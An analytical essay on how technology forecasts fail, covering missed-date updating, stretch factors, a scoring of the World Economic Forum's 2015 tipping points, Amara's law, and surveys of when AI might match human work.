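Continued effort is poor evidence that a technology is coming. *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (Benkert and Letina, 2024) models a researcher who chooses in each period which of several projects to fund, when at most one can succeed. If the search is worth starting, the best policy is to continue until the innovation turns up, even though it may never do so. A company could therefore be acting rationally by still trying after 20 years, and yet never succeed.

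### The failures nobody remembers

Gwern admits that people remember successful companies and forget the failed ones, so success looks more predictable than it was. The same bias affects which technologies people choose as examples. Because smartphones and online pet food eventually arrived, they are good examples of being early.

Suppose people forecast 100 technologies, of which 50 arrive late and 50 never arrive. Thirty years later, people remember 45 of the late ones and five of those that never arrived. Of the remembered forecasts, 90% will look right but too early, compared with 50% of all the forecasts.

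A list of forecasts fixed in advance protects against this. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 list includes human hibernation and digging with nuclear explosives, which hardly anyone now mentions as ideas ahead of their time. Gwern's main source, the 1988 book about the Media Lab, also predates the outcomes, but Gwern gives examples from it rather than a count of hits and misses. The book is also mostly about computing and communications, where forecasts have done unusually well.

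Hindsight can also make a forecast look wrong when the technology is only late. Visitors to the 1964 New York World's Fair saw a videophone, and when it failed to replace the telephone, people explained that nobody wanted to put on make-up before a call. But by 2012 Gwern's aunt was using an iPhone to video chat with her daughter, so the early videophones had probably failed because they weren't good enough.

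### "Off on timing"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and recorded what the experts said when they turned out to be wrong. LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book on the project, lists seven defences. One was that the forecast was right but at the wrong time. Others were that an unlikely shock had intervened and that the outcome had been a close call. In a talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), Tetlock said experts were then saying "I'll be proved right later" about the Iraq War.

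Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything, and foxes, who combine many ideas and doubt grand theories. Hedgehogs forecast worse and relied on the defences more. Tetlock also calculated how far each group should have changed its views after a wrong forecast, given the odds its members had stated beforehand. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes moved 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs 19%. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs moved 80% of the prescribed amount after a correct forecast, so they changed their views much more when events supported their theories.

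To test whether hedgehogs, the experts who rely on one big idea, had just been unlucky with dates, Tetlock gave partial credit for claimed near misses. This helped them because they had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly generous credit closed their gap with the other experts. His experts were forecasting politics, but technology forecasters use the same defence. In 1997 the futurists Peter Schwartz and Peter Leyden wrote in *Wired* that people would reach Mars by 2020. As Karpf recounts in *The Curse of the Long Boom*, Leyden later wrote that this "might take another decade or so" and judged that the broad story had come true.

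Ray Kurzweil's grading of his own forecasts shows the same pattern. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports his verdicts on 108 predictions he made in 1999 for 2009. He marked 89 entirely correct, attributed 15 of the other 19 to timing, and called only one "just wrong". Other people have graded him much lower. Assessors in *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) judged more than half of his 20-year predictions strongly wrong, while an earlier round had found his ten-year predictions about evenly right and wrong. Delays of a few years shouldn't make 20-year forecasts so much worse than ten-year ones, although delays that grow with the horizon might.

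Forecasters who say they were right but too early are sometimes correct. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored answers from 1988 about which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. Anyone who expected North Korea to do so looked wrong in 1993 and 1998, but it tested a weapon in 2006. However, only North Korea, India and Pakistan, out of 21 candidates, had declared themselves nuclear powers by 2022. Forecasts that any of the other 18 would do so had still not come true after more than 30 years.

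### How far a missed date should move you

When a predicted technology hasn't arrived, you can estimate the probability that it is late rather than never coming. Suppose you think it has an 80% chance of ever arriving. Suppose also that, if it is coming, it has the same chance of arriving each year and the median wait is five years.

Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for a chance that builds up over time. With a yearly chance *f*, the probability that the event happens within *T* years is

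$$P = 1 - (1-f)^T$$

A median wait of five years means that *P* is 50% when *T* is 5, which makes *f* about 13%. After ten years *P* is 75%, so a technology that is coming still has a 25% chance of not having arrived. One that is never coming is certain not to have arrived. The chance of never, after ten years without the technology, is therefore

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25} = 50\%$$

| Years without it | Chance of never | Chance that it comes in the next five years |
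|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 25% |
| 15 | 67% | 17% |
| 20 | 80% | 10% |

The odds that the forecast never comes true double every five years, from one to four at the start to four to one after 20 years. So one missed date should cause moderate doubt, and several should cause a lot. If Tetlock's experts revised their beliefs here as they did for their own forecasts, after ten years the foxes would put the probability that it never comes true at about 38%, and the hedgehogs would put it at only 26%.

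The chance that a forecast that has not yet come true never will depends heavily on the chance assigned at the start. Someone who initially gave a forecast a 5% chance of never coming true should raise that to 17% after ten years of waiting. In Mullins's data, 43% of the forecasts had not come true, and starting from that figure gives 75%. That is too high, because the 43% includes some forecasts that were merely late.

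People who have waited a long time often feel that success must be close. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) shows that this can be partly right, because the chance that the next attempt will work can rise while the chance of ever succeeding falls. Suppose a battery maker has ten candidate materials, each with an 8% chance of being the one that works, and a 20% chance that none does. After five failures, the chance that any will work has dropped from 80% to 67%, but the chance for the next one has risen from 8% to 13%. This holds only if the candidates are running out. In the table above, nothing is running out, so both chances fall.

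### Narrow forecasts and bad schedules

A missed date is stronger evidence that a technology will never arrive when the forecaster was more confident about the timing. In the example, the forecaster gave the technology a 75% chance of arriving within ten years if it was coming at all. The table below varies that 75% and keeps the starting chance that the technology never arrives at 20%.

| Chance of arrival within ten years, if it is coming | Chance of never, after ten years without it |
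|---|---|
| 50% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% |
| 95% | 83% |
| 99% | 96% |

A forecaster who was 99% sure of the schedule should now have almost given up on the technology. Few people give up after missing a confident date, and one good reason not to is that the schedule may have been worthless. Suppose there was an even chance of that, and that without the schedule the median wait would be 20 years. A technology that will eventually arrive would then have a 36% chance of taking more than ten years. If it had not arrived by then, the chance that it never would is only 41%.

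Missing a narrow range of dates is strong evidence against either the technology or the forecaster's ability to judge timing. Forecasters who blame the timing should accept that they are poor judges of it and give much wider ranges next time. Musk's missed dates for self-driving Teslas are strong evidence that his dates are unreliable, but weak evidence that such cars are impossible.

### Signs that separate late from wrong

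The worked example assumes that a technology has the same chance of arriving every year, which is often false. After 48 years without the videophone arriving, the same calculation would have given a more than 99% chance that it never would. But its yearly chance was close to zero until cameras, screens and networks became cheap, and then it rose quickly. Evidence about what a technology still needs can therefore matter more than the number of years that have passed.

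Forecasters should decide before the deadline what evidence would show that a missed forecast is late rather than wrong, because afterwards almost any progress can be taken as a good sign. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival camps negotiate bets in advance and keep scorecards that encourage the losers to honour the bets.

If a forecast is merely late, the technology should be reaching interim milestones on the way to the forecast event. Driverless taxis carried the public in a Phoenix suburb, then in San Francisco and then in 14 cities, so the forecasts of driverless rides look late rather than wrong. But a milestone is useful evidence only if it makes the forecast event more likely. Cultured meat was first sold in 2020, but at a loss and in tiny amounts, which was little evidence that mass production would follow.

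**Steadily falling cost.** If a product costs eight times what most buyers will pay, and its cost falls 20% a year, it will reach their price in

$$\frac{\ln(1/8)}{\ln(0.8)} \approx 9.3 \text{ years}$$

A cost that falls 10% a year takes nearly 20 years to drop to an eighth of its starting level, and if the cost is not falling, there is no date to estimate. Solar modules had been getting about 10% cheaper every year since 1980, so someone waiting for a particular price could estimate when it would come. Falling costs matter less when the target is very far away. Halving the cost of a 3D-printed part makes printing competitive for batches of a few thousand, but not for a million.

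**A date that stays put.** If a forecast date slips by *r* years for every year that passes, the remaining wait shrinks by only 1 − *r* years each year. If the slipping continues, the stretch factor will be

$$\frac{1}{1-r}$$

If a forecast date slips six months every year, the wait is twice as long as first predicted, a stretch factor of 2, but if it slips a full year every year, the event never arrives. In December 2015 Musk said full autonomy was about two years away. In April 2017 he said people would be able to sleep in a moving Tesla in about two years, so the predicted wait had not shortened in 16 months.

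Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, found that people forecasting the arrival of AI most often put it 15 to 25 years ahead. If forecasters name the same wait whenever someone asks, the predicted date moves a year later every year. Armstrong and Sotala thought experts and non-experts were alike in this, but AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* corrects them and finds that forecasts look fairly different from group to group.

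A slipping forecast date is informative only if the forecaster is watching the technology closely. The median date in the surveys of machine learning researchers moved three years later between 2016 and 2022, partly because many respondents had not noticed what AI could already do. The formula gives a stretch factor of 2 for that slip, but the tasks with known dates took about half the forecast time.

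Another technology can also overtake the one forecast by doing its job first. In 2001 a National Academies study group expected networked sensors to spread everywhere as "smart dust", tiny battery-powered devices scattered around the environment. Waldo (2017), one of its members, writes in *Prematurely right…* that the group got much of the big picture right and almost all of the details wrong. The sensors did spread, as forecast, but inside phones, which people kept charged and helped to calibrate. Smart dust may now never arrive, because phones have taken over much of the work it was meant to do. Cheap driverless taxis could likewise take over much of the work forecast for self-driving family cars.

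## Are forecasts too late as often as they are too soon?

Self-driving cars and cultured meat are famous for developing more slowly than forecast, and solar power and AI for developing faster. Counting forecasts about these subjects can't show which error is more common, because anyone who picks them today knows how they turned out. A fairer count starts from a list of subjects that forecasters chose before the outcomes were known.

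The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) lists 21 "tipping points", moments when a technology enters mainstream life. A council of software executives and academics chose them. In March 2015 the Forum began asking executives and experts in information and communications technology when each would happen, and it received 816 responses. The possible answers ran from "it has already happened" to "20+ years", plus "never".

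The Forum averaged the answers into one date for each tipping point, ranging from 2018 to 2027. It left out the "never" answers because any number of years assigned to them would be arbitrary. This hardly matters for driverless cars, since only 1% answered "never". But 30.5% thought that no company would ever have an AI on its board of directors, so the published date of 2026 is the average for only the other 69.5%. The Forum considered counting each "never" as 50 years, which would have moved that date to about 2038. The averages therefore show when respondents expected something to happen if it happened at all, but leave out their doubts about whether it would.

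### Scoring the 21 tipping points

The rows on internet and phone use are based on two sources. ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's people use the internet, up from 74% in 2025. *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the same figures, adds that 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of any kind. Most of the other verdicts are based on well-known examples, or on gaps so wide that an exact count isn't needed.

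In the table, "late" means the world still seems to be moving towards the threshold. "Unlikely" means progress has stalled or reversed, or another product has taken over the job. "Disputed" means the verdict depends on how strictly one reads the wording. Someone else could reasonably label a few rows differently.

| Tipping point | Average date | Expected by 2025 | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
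|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of people have unlimited free storage | 2018 | 91% | 76% are online (ITU); Google ended unlimited free photo storage in 2021 | Unlikely |
| First robotic pharmacist in the US | 2021 | 86% | A San Francisco hospital pharmacy had robots dispensing pills in 2011; no robot holds a licence | Disputed |
| 1 trillion sensors online | 2022 | 89% | About 20 billion connected devices, besides phones and computers | Late |
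| 10% of people wear connected clothes | 2022 | 91% | Clothes are a novelty; roughly half a billion people (6%) wear smartwatches | Unlikely |
| First 3D-printed car in production | 2022 | 84% | Local Motors built a few largely printed shuttle buses, then closed in 2022 | Disputed |
| First implantable mobile phone on sale | 2023 | 82% | None known | Unlikely |
| 80% of people have a digital presence | 2023 | 84% | 76% are online (ITU) | Late |
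| 10% of reading glasses are connected | 2023 | 86% | Smart glasses have sold in the tens of millions at most | Late |
| First government replaces its census with big data | 2023 | 83% | Denmark took its 1981 census entirely from official registers | Disputed |
| First tax collected via a blockchain | 2023 | 73% | Ohio let businesses pay in bitcoin from 2018, through a firm that converted it to dollars | Disputed |
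| 90% of people use smartphones | 2023 | 81% | 84% of those over ten own any mobile phone (王) | Late |
| 90% of people have regular internet access | 2024 | 79% | 76% (ITU) | Late |
| First transplant of a 3D-printed liver | 2024 | 76% | None known | Late |
| Over half of home internet traffic is for appliances | 2024 | 70% | Video takes up most of it | Unlikely |
| 5% of consumer products are 3D-printed | 2025 | 81% | Consumer printers use about 0.02% of the world's plastic | Unlikely |
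| AI performs 30% of corporate audits | 2025 | 75% | Auditors use AI tools, but people sign the opinions | Disputed |
| More trips by car sharing than in private cars | 2025 | 67% | Uber carries about 40 million trips a day; Americans alone make several hundred million by car | Unlikely |
| Driverless cars are 10% of cars on US roads | 2026 | 78% | Waymo, the largest operator, has about 3,800 | Late |
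| First AI on a company board | 2026 | 45% | A Hong Kong investment firm claimed one in 2014, and Kazakhstan's state fund in 2025 | Disputed |
| First city of over 50,000 without traffic lights | 2026 | 64% | Thimphu, the capital of Bhutan, has never relied on them | Disputed |
| 10% of world GDP is stored on blockchains | 2027 | 58% | Crypto assets peaked at about 3.5% in 2025 | Not due |

Thirteen of the 21 tipping points have clearly failed to arrive by their dates. This count assumes that there won't be some 28 million driverless cars on American roads by the end of 2026, three weeks from now. Seven of the 13 look late, and six look unlikely ever to happen in the form respondents had in mind. Another seven are disputed, and one is not yet due. No tipping point clearly arrived on time or early, though on a generous reading, tax collection by blockchain came five years early and the 3D-printed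 car about three.

The respondents were also confident, in that more than 80% of them expected each of 11 tipping points by 2025. If we treat the share expecting each tipping point as the group's probability, its Brier score on the 14 undisputed items is 0.64, worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Counting all seven disputed items as successes would only improve the score to 0.46.

Only 1% of respondents said driverless cars would never make up 10% of American cars, and only 2.3% said 3D printers would never make 5% of consumer products. Current levels are still hundreds or thousands of times below both thresholds. Even if the number of driverless cars doubled every year from Waymo's 3,800, they would not reach 10% of American cars until about 2039, a stretch factor of 2.2. Respondents were most doubtful about an AI board member, which is one of the few tipping points that has arguably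 happened.

This list leans heavily towards forecasts that were too soon. If early and late errors were equally likely and independent, all 13 misses would be too soon about once in 8,000 tries. But the errors weren't independent, because the same 816 people dated every item and several items depend on the same thing, such as how many people are online. Still, nearly every date has now passed, so an event that happened early would be as easy to see as one that hadn't happened by its date.

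### Five technologies in one table

The forecasts about cars, solar power, printing, meat and machine learning look more balanced. The table gives a few of the most informative for each technology.

| Technology | Forecaster | Milestone | Horizon, in years | Stretch factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Zimmer of Lyft | Fully autonomous rides in a big city | 5 to 6 | 1.3 to 1.6 | Timing, too soon |
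| | Ford | High-volume level 4 car | 5 | At least 2.0 | Open, too soon; direction for Ford, which gave up |
| | Musk | Complete autonomy in a Tesla | 2 | More than 5 | Open, too soon |
| | Brooks | Driverless taxis in a major city, not before 2032 | 14 | At most 0.43 | Timing, too late |
| Solar power | IEA, 2015 | 1,066 GW in 2040 | 25 | At most 0.32 | Timing and size, too late |
| | Bloomberg New Energy Finance | About 3,600 GW in 2040 | 25 | 0.4 to 0.5 | Timing, too late |
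| | Farmer and Lafond | Module price trend | About 10 | About 0.5 | Timing, too late |
| 3D printing | Gartner, 2015 | 5.6 million printers a year | 4 | 2.5 to 2.75 | Timing, too soon |
| | Wohlers Associates, 2014 | $21 billion of revenue | 6 | 1.7 | Timing, too soon |
| | McKinsey Global Institute | Impact of $230 billion or more | 12 | At least 1.1 | Size |
| Cultured meat | Just | First product on sale | 1 | 3.4 | Timing, too soon |
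| | Memphis Meats | Cost of $3 to $4 a pound | 3 | At least 2.3 | Open, too soon |
| Machine learning | Surveyed researchers | Simple Python programs | 8 | 0.6 | Timing, too late |
| | Surveyed researchers | Match the best Putnam entrants | 34 | 0.3 | Timing, too late |
| | Surveyed researchers | Fold laundry like a shop assistant | 6 | At least 1.3 | Open when last graded, too soon |
| | Hinton | Fewer radiologists needed | 5 | None | Direction |

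Of the 16 errors, ten are about timing, one is about size, one is about direction and four are still open. This supports the popular claim that forecasts fail more on timing than on direction, but less strongly than it seems to, because any of the open forecasts could still become a direction error. The Forum's list gives the claim less support, since six of its 13 clear misses look likely to end as direction errors. Mullins's older sample also had more forecasts that had not come true than forecasts that came true at the wrong time.

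Eight of the 16 forecasts were too soon and six too late, which is close to the balance that Fye and colleagues reported. But the errors for each technology ran almost entirely in one direction. Cultured meat forecasts were nearly all too soon, and solar forecasts were nearly all too late. The total looks even because it combines solar power and machine learning with cars, meat and printers, so it doesn't help someone decide whether to wait for one particular technology.

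### Firsts, shares, costs and replacements

The type of milestone being forecast matters as much as the technology. Eight of the Forum's tipping points are firsts, such as the first printed liver or the first tax paid by blockchain. The other 13 are shares or amounts, such as 10% of cars.

Only two of the eight firsts, the liver and the implantable phone, have clearly not happened. The other six arguably have, four of them before the Forum's survey. Of the 13 forecasts of shares and amounts, 11 have been missed, one is disputed and one is not yet due. A first needs only one hospital, city or company seeking publicity, while a share depends on the choices of millions of people who already own something that works. Firsts are therefore easier to forecast correctly, but planners usually need to know about shares.

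Solar capacity is the major exception because it grew much faster than forecast. Unlike cars and appliances, solar panels don't require buyers to change their habits, because they supply the same electricity through existing wires.

Specific products almost always went on sale later than forecast. But forecasts of capability erred in both directions, predicting driverless rides too soon and Python programs too late.

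Cost forecasts did well when they extended a long record. Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors* describes a study in which researchers from the Santa Fe Institute and MIT compared several formulas for falling costs on 62 technologies and concluded that technological progress is predictable. Farmer and Lafond based their forecast on more than 30 years of module prices. Memphis Meats had a few years of prototypes behind its target of $3 to $4 a pound, so it was setting a goal more than extending a trend.

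Forecasts that a new thing will replace an old one are the most prone to errors of direction. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* reports that the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905, even though railways were expected to replace them, because horses were needed to carry the extra goods and passengers to the station. Hinton's advice about radiologists has the same flaw, as does the expectation that printers would displace moulding. The Forum's respondents made a similar mistake in expecting shared cars to overtake private ones by 2025.

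### Who gets it wrong, and which way

| Kind of forecaster | Forecasts compared | Usual error | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies selling the product | Ford, BMW, Musk, Just, Memphis Meats | Too soon | Honda was three months late |
| Official agencies | The IEA and EIA on solar power | Too late | The IEA was right that renewable additions would pause in 2018 |
| Surveyed researchers | The 2016 machine learning survey | Too late on language and mathematics | Too soon on laundry and several games |
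| Surveyed executives | The Forum's tipping points | Too soon | Two or three disputed firsts |
| Sceptics | Brooks on driverless taxis | Too late | Right about private cars and big fleets |

Each kind of forecaster in the table mostly forecast a different technology, so the table can't show whether companies are generally more optimistic than officials. If the IEA had written about cultured meat in 2015, it might have been too optimistic as well. We can compare kinds of forecasters only where several of them forecast the same thing.

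That comparison is possible for solar power, where the sellers' trade associations and Greenpeace produced a more accurate scenario than the agency did. On driverless taxis, Zimmer's date for the first rides in a big city was closer than Brooks's, but Brooks predicted what came after more accurately than any of the executives did.

Sceptics are also at a disadvantage because people collect their worst quotations. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, cites the economist Paul Krugman's 1998 forecast that by about 2005 the internet would prove to have had no more effect on the economy than the fax machine. Nobody compiles lists of sceptics who were right, such as those who said in 1998 that Pets.com would fail. Some of the famous quotations may not be real. In the best known, the head of IBM put world demand at five computers, but Scientific American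 reports only that he "is said to have" predicted this.

### Incentives, caution and straight lines

Incentives are only part of the reason forecasts come too soon. Ford, Musk and the meat start-ups all had something to gain from an early date, and all of them named dates that were too soon, but people with nothing to sell made the same error. The Forum's respondents worked in information technology, and hardly any of them can have been selling printed livers or implantable phones, yet they were too soon about almost everything. Open Philanthropy recounts that Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted in the late 1950s that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. It took about 40. Simon may have wanted attention for a young field, but he had no product to launch.

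Caution is a poor explanation for forecasts that are too late. Even the IEA's climate scenario, which assumed strong policies, was far too low on solar. The machine learning researchers' forecasts don't fit that explanation either. Their dates for the tasks as a group were about right in 2023, and general caution would have made their laundry and games forecasts too late along with the rest.

A third possibility is that people extend growth in a straight line when it is really compounding. For solar power this works almost too well. The world had 176 GW at the end of 2014 and was adding about 40 GW a year. Someone with a ruler would have forecast

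$$176 + 11 \times 40 = 616 \text{ GW in } 2025$$

The IEA forecast 560 GW, and the actual figure was around 2,800 GW. The agency's model was far more complex than a straight-line extrapolation, but its forecast was slightly less accurate.

However, straight-line thinking can't be a general habit, because Gartner and Wohlers Associates made the opposite mistake with 3D printing and assumed that a burst of fast growth would last.

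The Forum's respondents seem to have done the same with smartphones. *Deep Shift* itself quotes a market forecast that the share of people with smartphones would rise from 28% in 2013 to 59% in 2019, or 31 points in six years. Reaching 90% by 2023 would have required another 31 points in four years. But *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* notes that the spread of new products tends to follow an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens when only the people hardest to reach are left.

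On such a curve the odds, meaning the share of people who have the product divided by the share who don't, grow by a constant percentage each year. Internet users went from 43% of the world in 2015, the figure in *Deep Shift*, to 76% in 2026, so the logarithm of the odds rose by about 0.13 a year. The wait until 90% is then

$$\frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{0.90/0.10}{0.76/0.24}\right)}{0.13} \approx 8 \text{ years}$$

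That gives 2034 instead of 2024, a stretch factor of about 2.1. This may still be optimistic, since growth in the latest year was slower than the average. Most people still offline are not about to buy a phone. According to 王, 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income ones.

Forecasters who extend recent growth without asking which part of the curve it came from can therefore be either too late or too soon. Near the bottom of the curve, a straight line gives dates that are too late, as the IEA's did. Further up, or after a temporary boom, an exponential line gives dates that are too soon. This explains the errors about solar power, printers and the internet items better than incentives or caution do. It explains little about cultured meat or Tesla's software, because nobody had a series of sales to extend. Incentives remain the most likely cause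 of those errors.

### Amara's law

The best-known claim about early and late errors is Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's short-run effect and underestimate its long-run one. Roy Amara, an engineer, ran the Institute for the Future, a think tank in California. Nobody has a firm source for the remark. Some reference works date it to 1978, but Ridley quotes a note from the forecaster Paul Saffo, who worked for Amara from 1984 and believes Amara first wrote it in a report in the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo adds that other people named the law and that Amara, who regarded it as an observation, was uncomfortable with the name.

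Amara did not say how long the short run is, which makes the law hard to refute, but later versions give specific periods. WIST (2023), a collection of quotations, traces one to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, in which Bill Gates writes that people expect too much of the next two years and too little of the next ten. Ridley thinks people expect too much of the first ten years and too little of the first 20, and get it about right at 15. A ten-year forecast should therefore be too timid according to Gates and too bold according to Ridley.

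The forecasts for the five technologies seem at first to support the law. In the combined table, leaving out Hinton, all eight forecasts with horizons of six years or less were too soon, and six of the seven with horizons of eight years or more were too late.

Most of that pattern comes from the calendar. Suppose a group of people made forecasts in 2016, all for 2036. By the end of 2026 the only ones that can have come true are those that came true in half the time or less. The ones that will be late are still waiting, and nobody will be able to score them for years. In general, the largest stretch factor that a fulfilled forecast can show is

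$$\frac{\text{years since the forecast}}{\text{horizon}}$$

The limit is about 0.3 for the Putnam forecast, which was made ten years ago with a horizon of 34 years. That forecast was certainly too late, but it is weak evidence about long-range forecasts in general, because a long-range forecast from 2016 that was too soon could not yet be in the table.

A better test needs long-range forecasts whose dates have passed. Twelve of the 13 clear misses on the Forum's list had horizons of seven to 11 years, and all 12 were too soon. That counts against Gates's version of the law and fits the first half of Ridley's. Mullins's long-range forecasts were on average only about a year too late, even with the unfulfilled ones left out. Neither set shows the general underestimate that the law's second half requires.

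The first half does better, but solar power is a large exception, since the IEA underestimated it even five years ahead. Short-range forecasts for cars, printers and meat were too soon, and the forecasters often had a product to sell.

Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) offers an economic explanation for both halves of the law. In the short run, designers overlook friction such as purchasing departments, training and staff who prefer their old routines. In the long run, thousands of firms adapt to the technology and build on each other's changes, and no forecaster can foresee the combined effect. One of its examples is VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities on dental X-rays. Dentists took to it because its coloured overlays helped persuade patients to have fillings, a benefit the designers learned about only from users. Friction fits the cases of the radiologists and the spread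 of driverless taxis from city to city. It fits cultured meat less well, because the product itself was not ready, and it can't explain solar power, which met plenty of friction and still beat the forecasts.

These examples were chosen to illustrate a law, and the column doesn't count the cases that go the other way. Ridley took a greater risk by applying the law in advance. After the Go program AlphaGo had beaten world champions, he predicted that in ten years people would be reporting that self-driving cars had fallen short of the forecasts, and that ten years after that the cars would "suddenly start popping up everywhere". The first part described the early 2020s fairly well but is already a little out of date. The second can be checked in the late 2030s, around the time when yearly doubling would bring driverless cars to a tenth of American traffic.

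### How little five cases can prove

Forecasts were mostly too soon for three of the five technologies and too late for two. Even if the five were a random sample of all technologies, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share that arrives later than forecast would run from about 15% to 95%, which rules out almost nothing. But they are the technologies that journalists and researchers kept writing about, a selection that favours dramatic failures and successes over technologies that arrived roughly on schedule.

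Adding more forecasts about the same five technologies barely helps. Dullaghan's 273 predictions provide a lot of evidence about cultured meat, but only about as much as one prediction would on whether technologies in general run late. The Forum's list is better because it covers many technologies, but its forecasts all come from one industry in 2015, an optimistic year.

It also omits software that holds a conversation, writes essays or produces working code, which hundreds of millions of people were using by 2025. Its three AI items are a driverless car, an auditor and a board member. Omissions like this are not counted, so such lists probably make forecasters look more consistently over-optimistic than they are.

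## How much weight should claims about AI timelines get?

Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most human work. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, so the best guide to their reliability is the record of similar forecasts. Some people who have studied that record expect such AI to arrive later than forecasters say, some expect it sooner, and others think nobody can date it with any confidence.

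### The dates on offer

The longest series of forecasts comes from surveys of machine learning researchers, which ask for the year by which there is a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the combined answer in 2016 as 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives it as 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. The date moved one year earlier in six years, then 13 years earlier in the year ChatGPT came out.

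In December 2024 more than 1,000 researchers answered another survey. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a famous open mathematics problem was about 2054. OpenAI's model solved one 21 months after the survey, a stretch factor of 0.06.

Forecasting panels tend to ask about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that has to be defined each time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, defines it for its expert panel as a commercial system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost of human labour. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median expert saw a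 50% chance of it happening by 2050. Multiplying the two gives only a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The AI Futures Project, which builds models of AI progress, expects much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. The last prediction in this year's State of AI Report is simply "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report does not define the term, so it is unclear how anyone could grade the prediction a year from now.

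| Forecasters | Asked in | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researchers | 2016 | HLMI | 2061 |
| Machine learning researchers | 2022 | HLMI | 2060 |
| Machine learning researchers | 2023 | HLMI | 2047 |
| Panel of experts | 2026 | AGI, non-physical work only | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Panel of superforecasters | 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| State of AI Report | 2026 | AGI, undefined | 2027 |
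| AI Futures Project | 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Part of the gap between 2027 and 2050 exists because the dates are for different milestones, and AI could take over AI research long before it could do every office job. But that doesn't explain why the panel gave a later date for AGI, which leaves out physical work, than researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for HLMI, which includes it.

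### How the wording changes the answer

Some of the disagreement comes from how people ask. In 2016 the surveyors asked some respondents how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, and the median answer was 40. They asked others for the chance of HLMI within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. Had the wording made no difference, it would have been about 50%. (The surveyors had meant to ask about 50 years, and their typing error happened to make the two answers comparable.)

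A third wording had an even larger effect. The surveyors asked some people about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before asking about all occupations. These respondents put a 50% chance of full automation 90 years away instead of 40. Among those who had to give probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation of labour. AI Impacts notes that full automation should be at least as likely as HLMI, since machines that can do every task can also do every job.

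Other forecasters have contradicted themselves in similar ways. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters spent four months on questions about threats to humanity. In a survey afterwards, the experts gave a 10% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in some year before 2100. Yet they gave a 16% chance that "transformative AI", defined as exactly that growth, would arrive by 2070.

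The headline dates also depend on how the surveyors combine the answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that it takes judgement both to fit curves to the answers and to merge them. Merging also hides wide disagreement. In 2016, the combined forecast was 30 years for respondents who had studied in Asia and 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

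### The case for later dates

Many people expect the predicted dates for AI to slip, as those for self-driving cars did. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) make the most detailed argument of this kind in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They list ten things that must happen by 2043 for AI to do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, for less than $25 an hour. They then estimate the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

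| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| AI learns skills faster than people do | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not delay it | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not delay it | 70% |
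| Pandemics do not delay it | 90% |
| Depressions do not delay it | 95% |

Multiplying the ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying that many probabilities almost always produces a low number. Even if every step had an 80% chance, the result would be only 11%. They reply that each step is necessary and that they accounted for success at one step making others more likely.

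Three years later, the first three estimates look low, at least for office work, because AI now writes software and proves theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. Treating those three steps as certain gives a 10% chance by 2043. The remaining doubt is about robots, factories, power stations and politics, so the argument is now mainly about how fast people can build and deploy things, which is where the car forecasts failed worst.

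Allyn-Feuer has some standing to make the comparison because he predicted in 2016 that level 4 cars would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021. He was right about the car companies' plans, though Waymo opened a small driverless taxi service near Phoenix in 2020.

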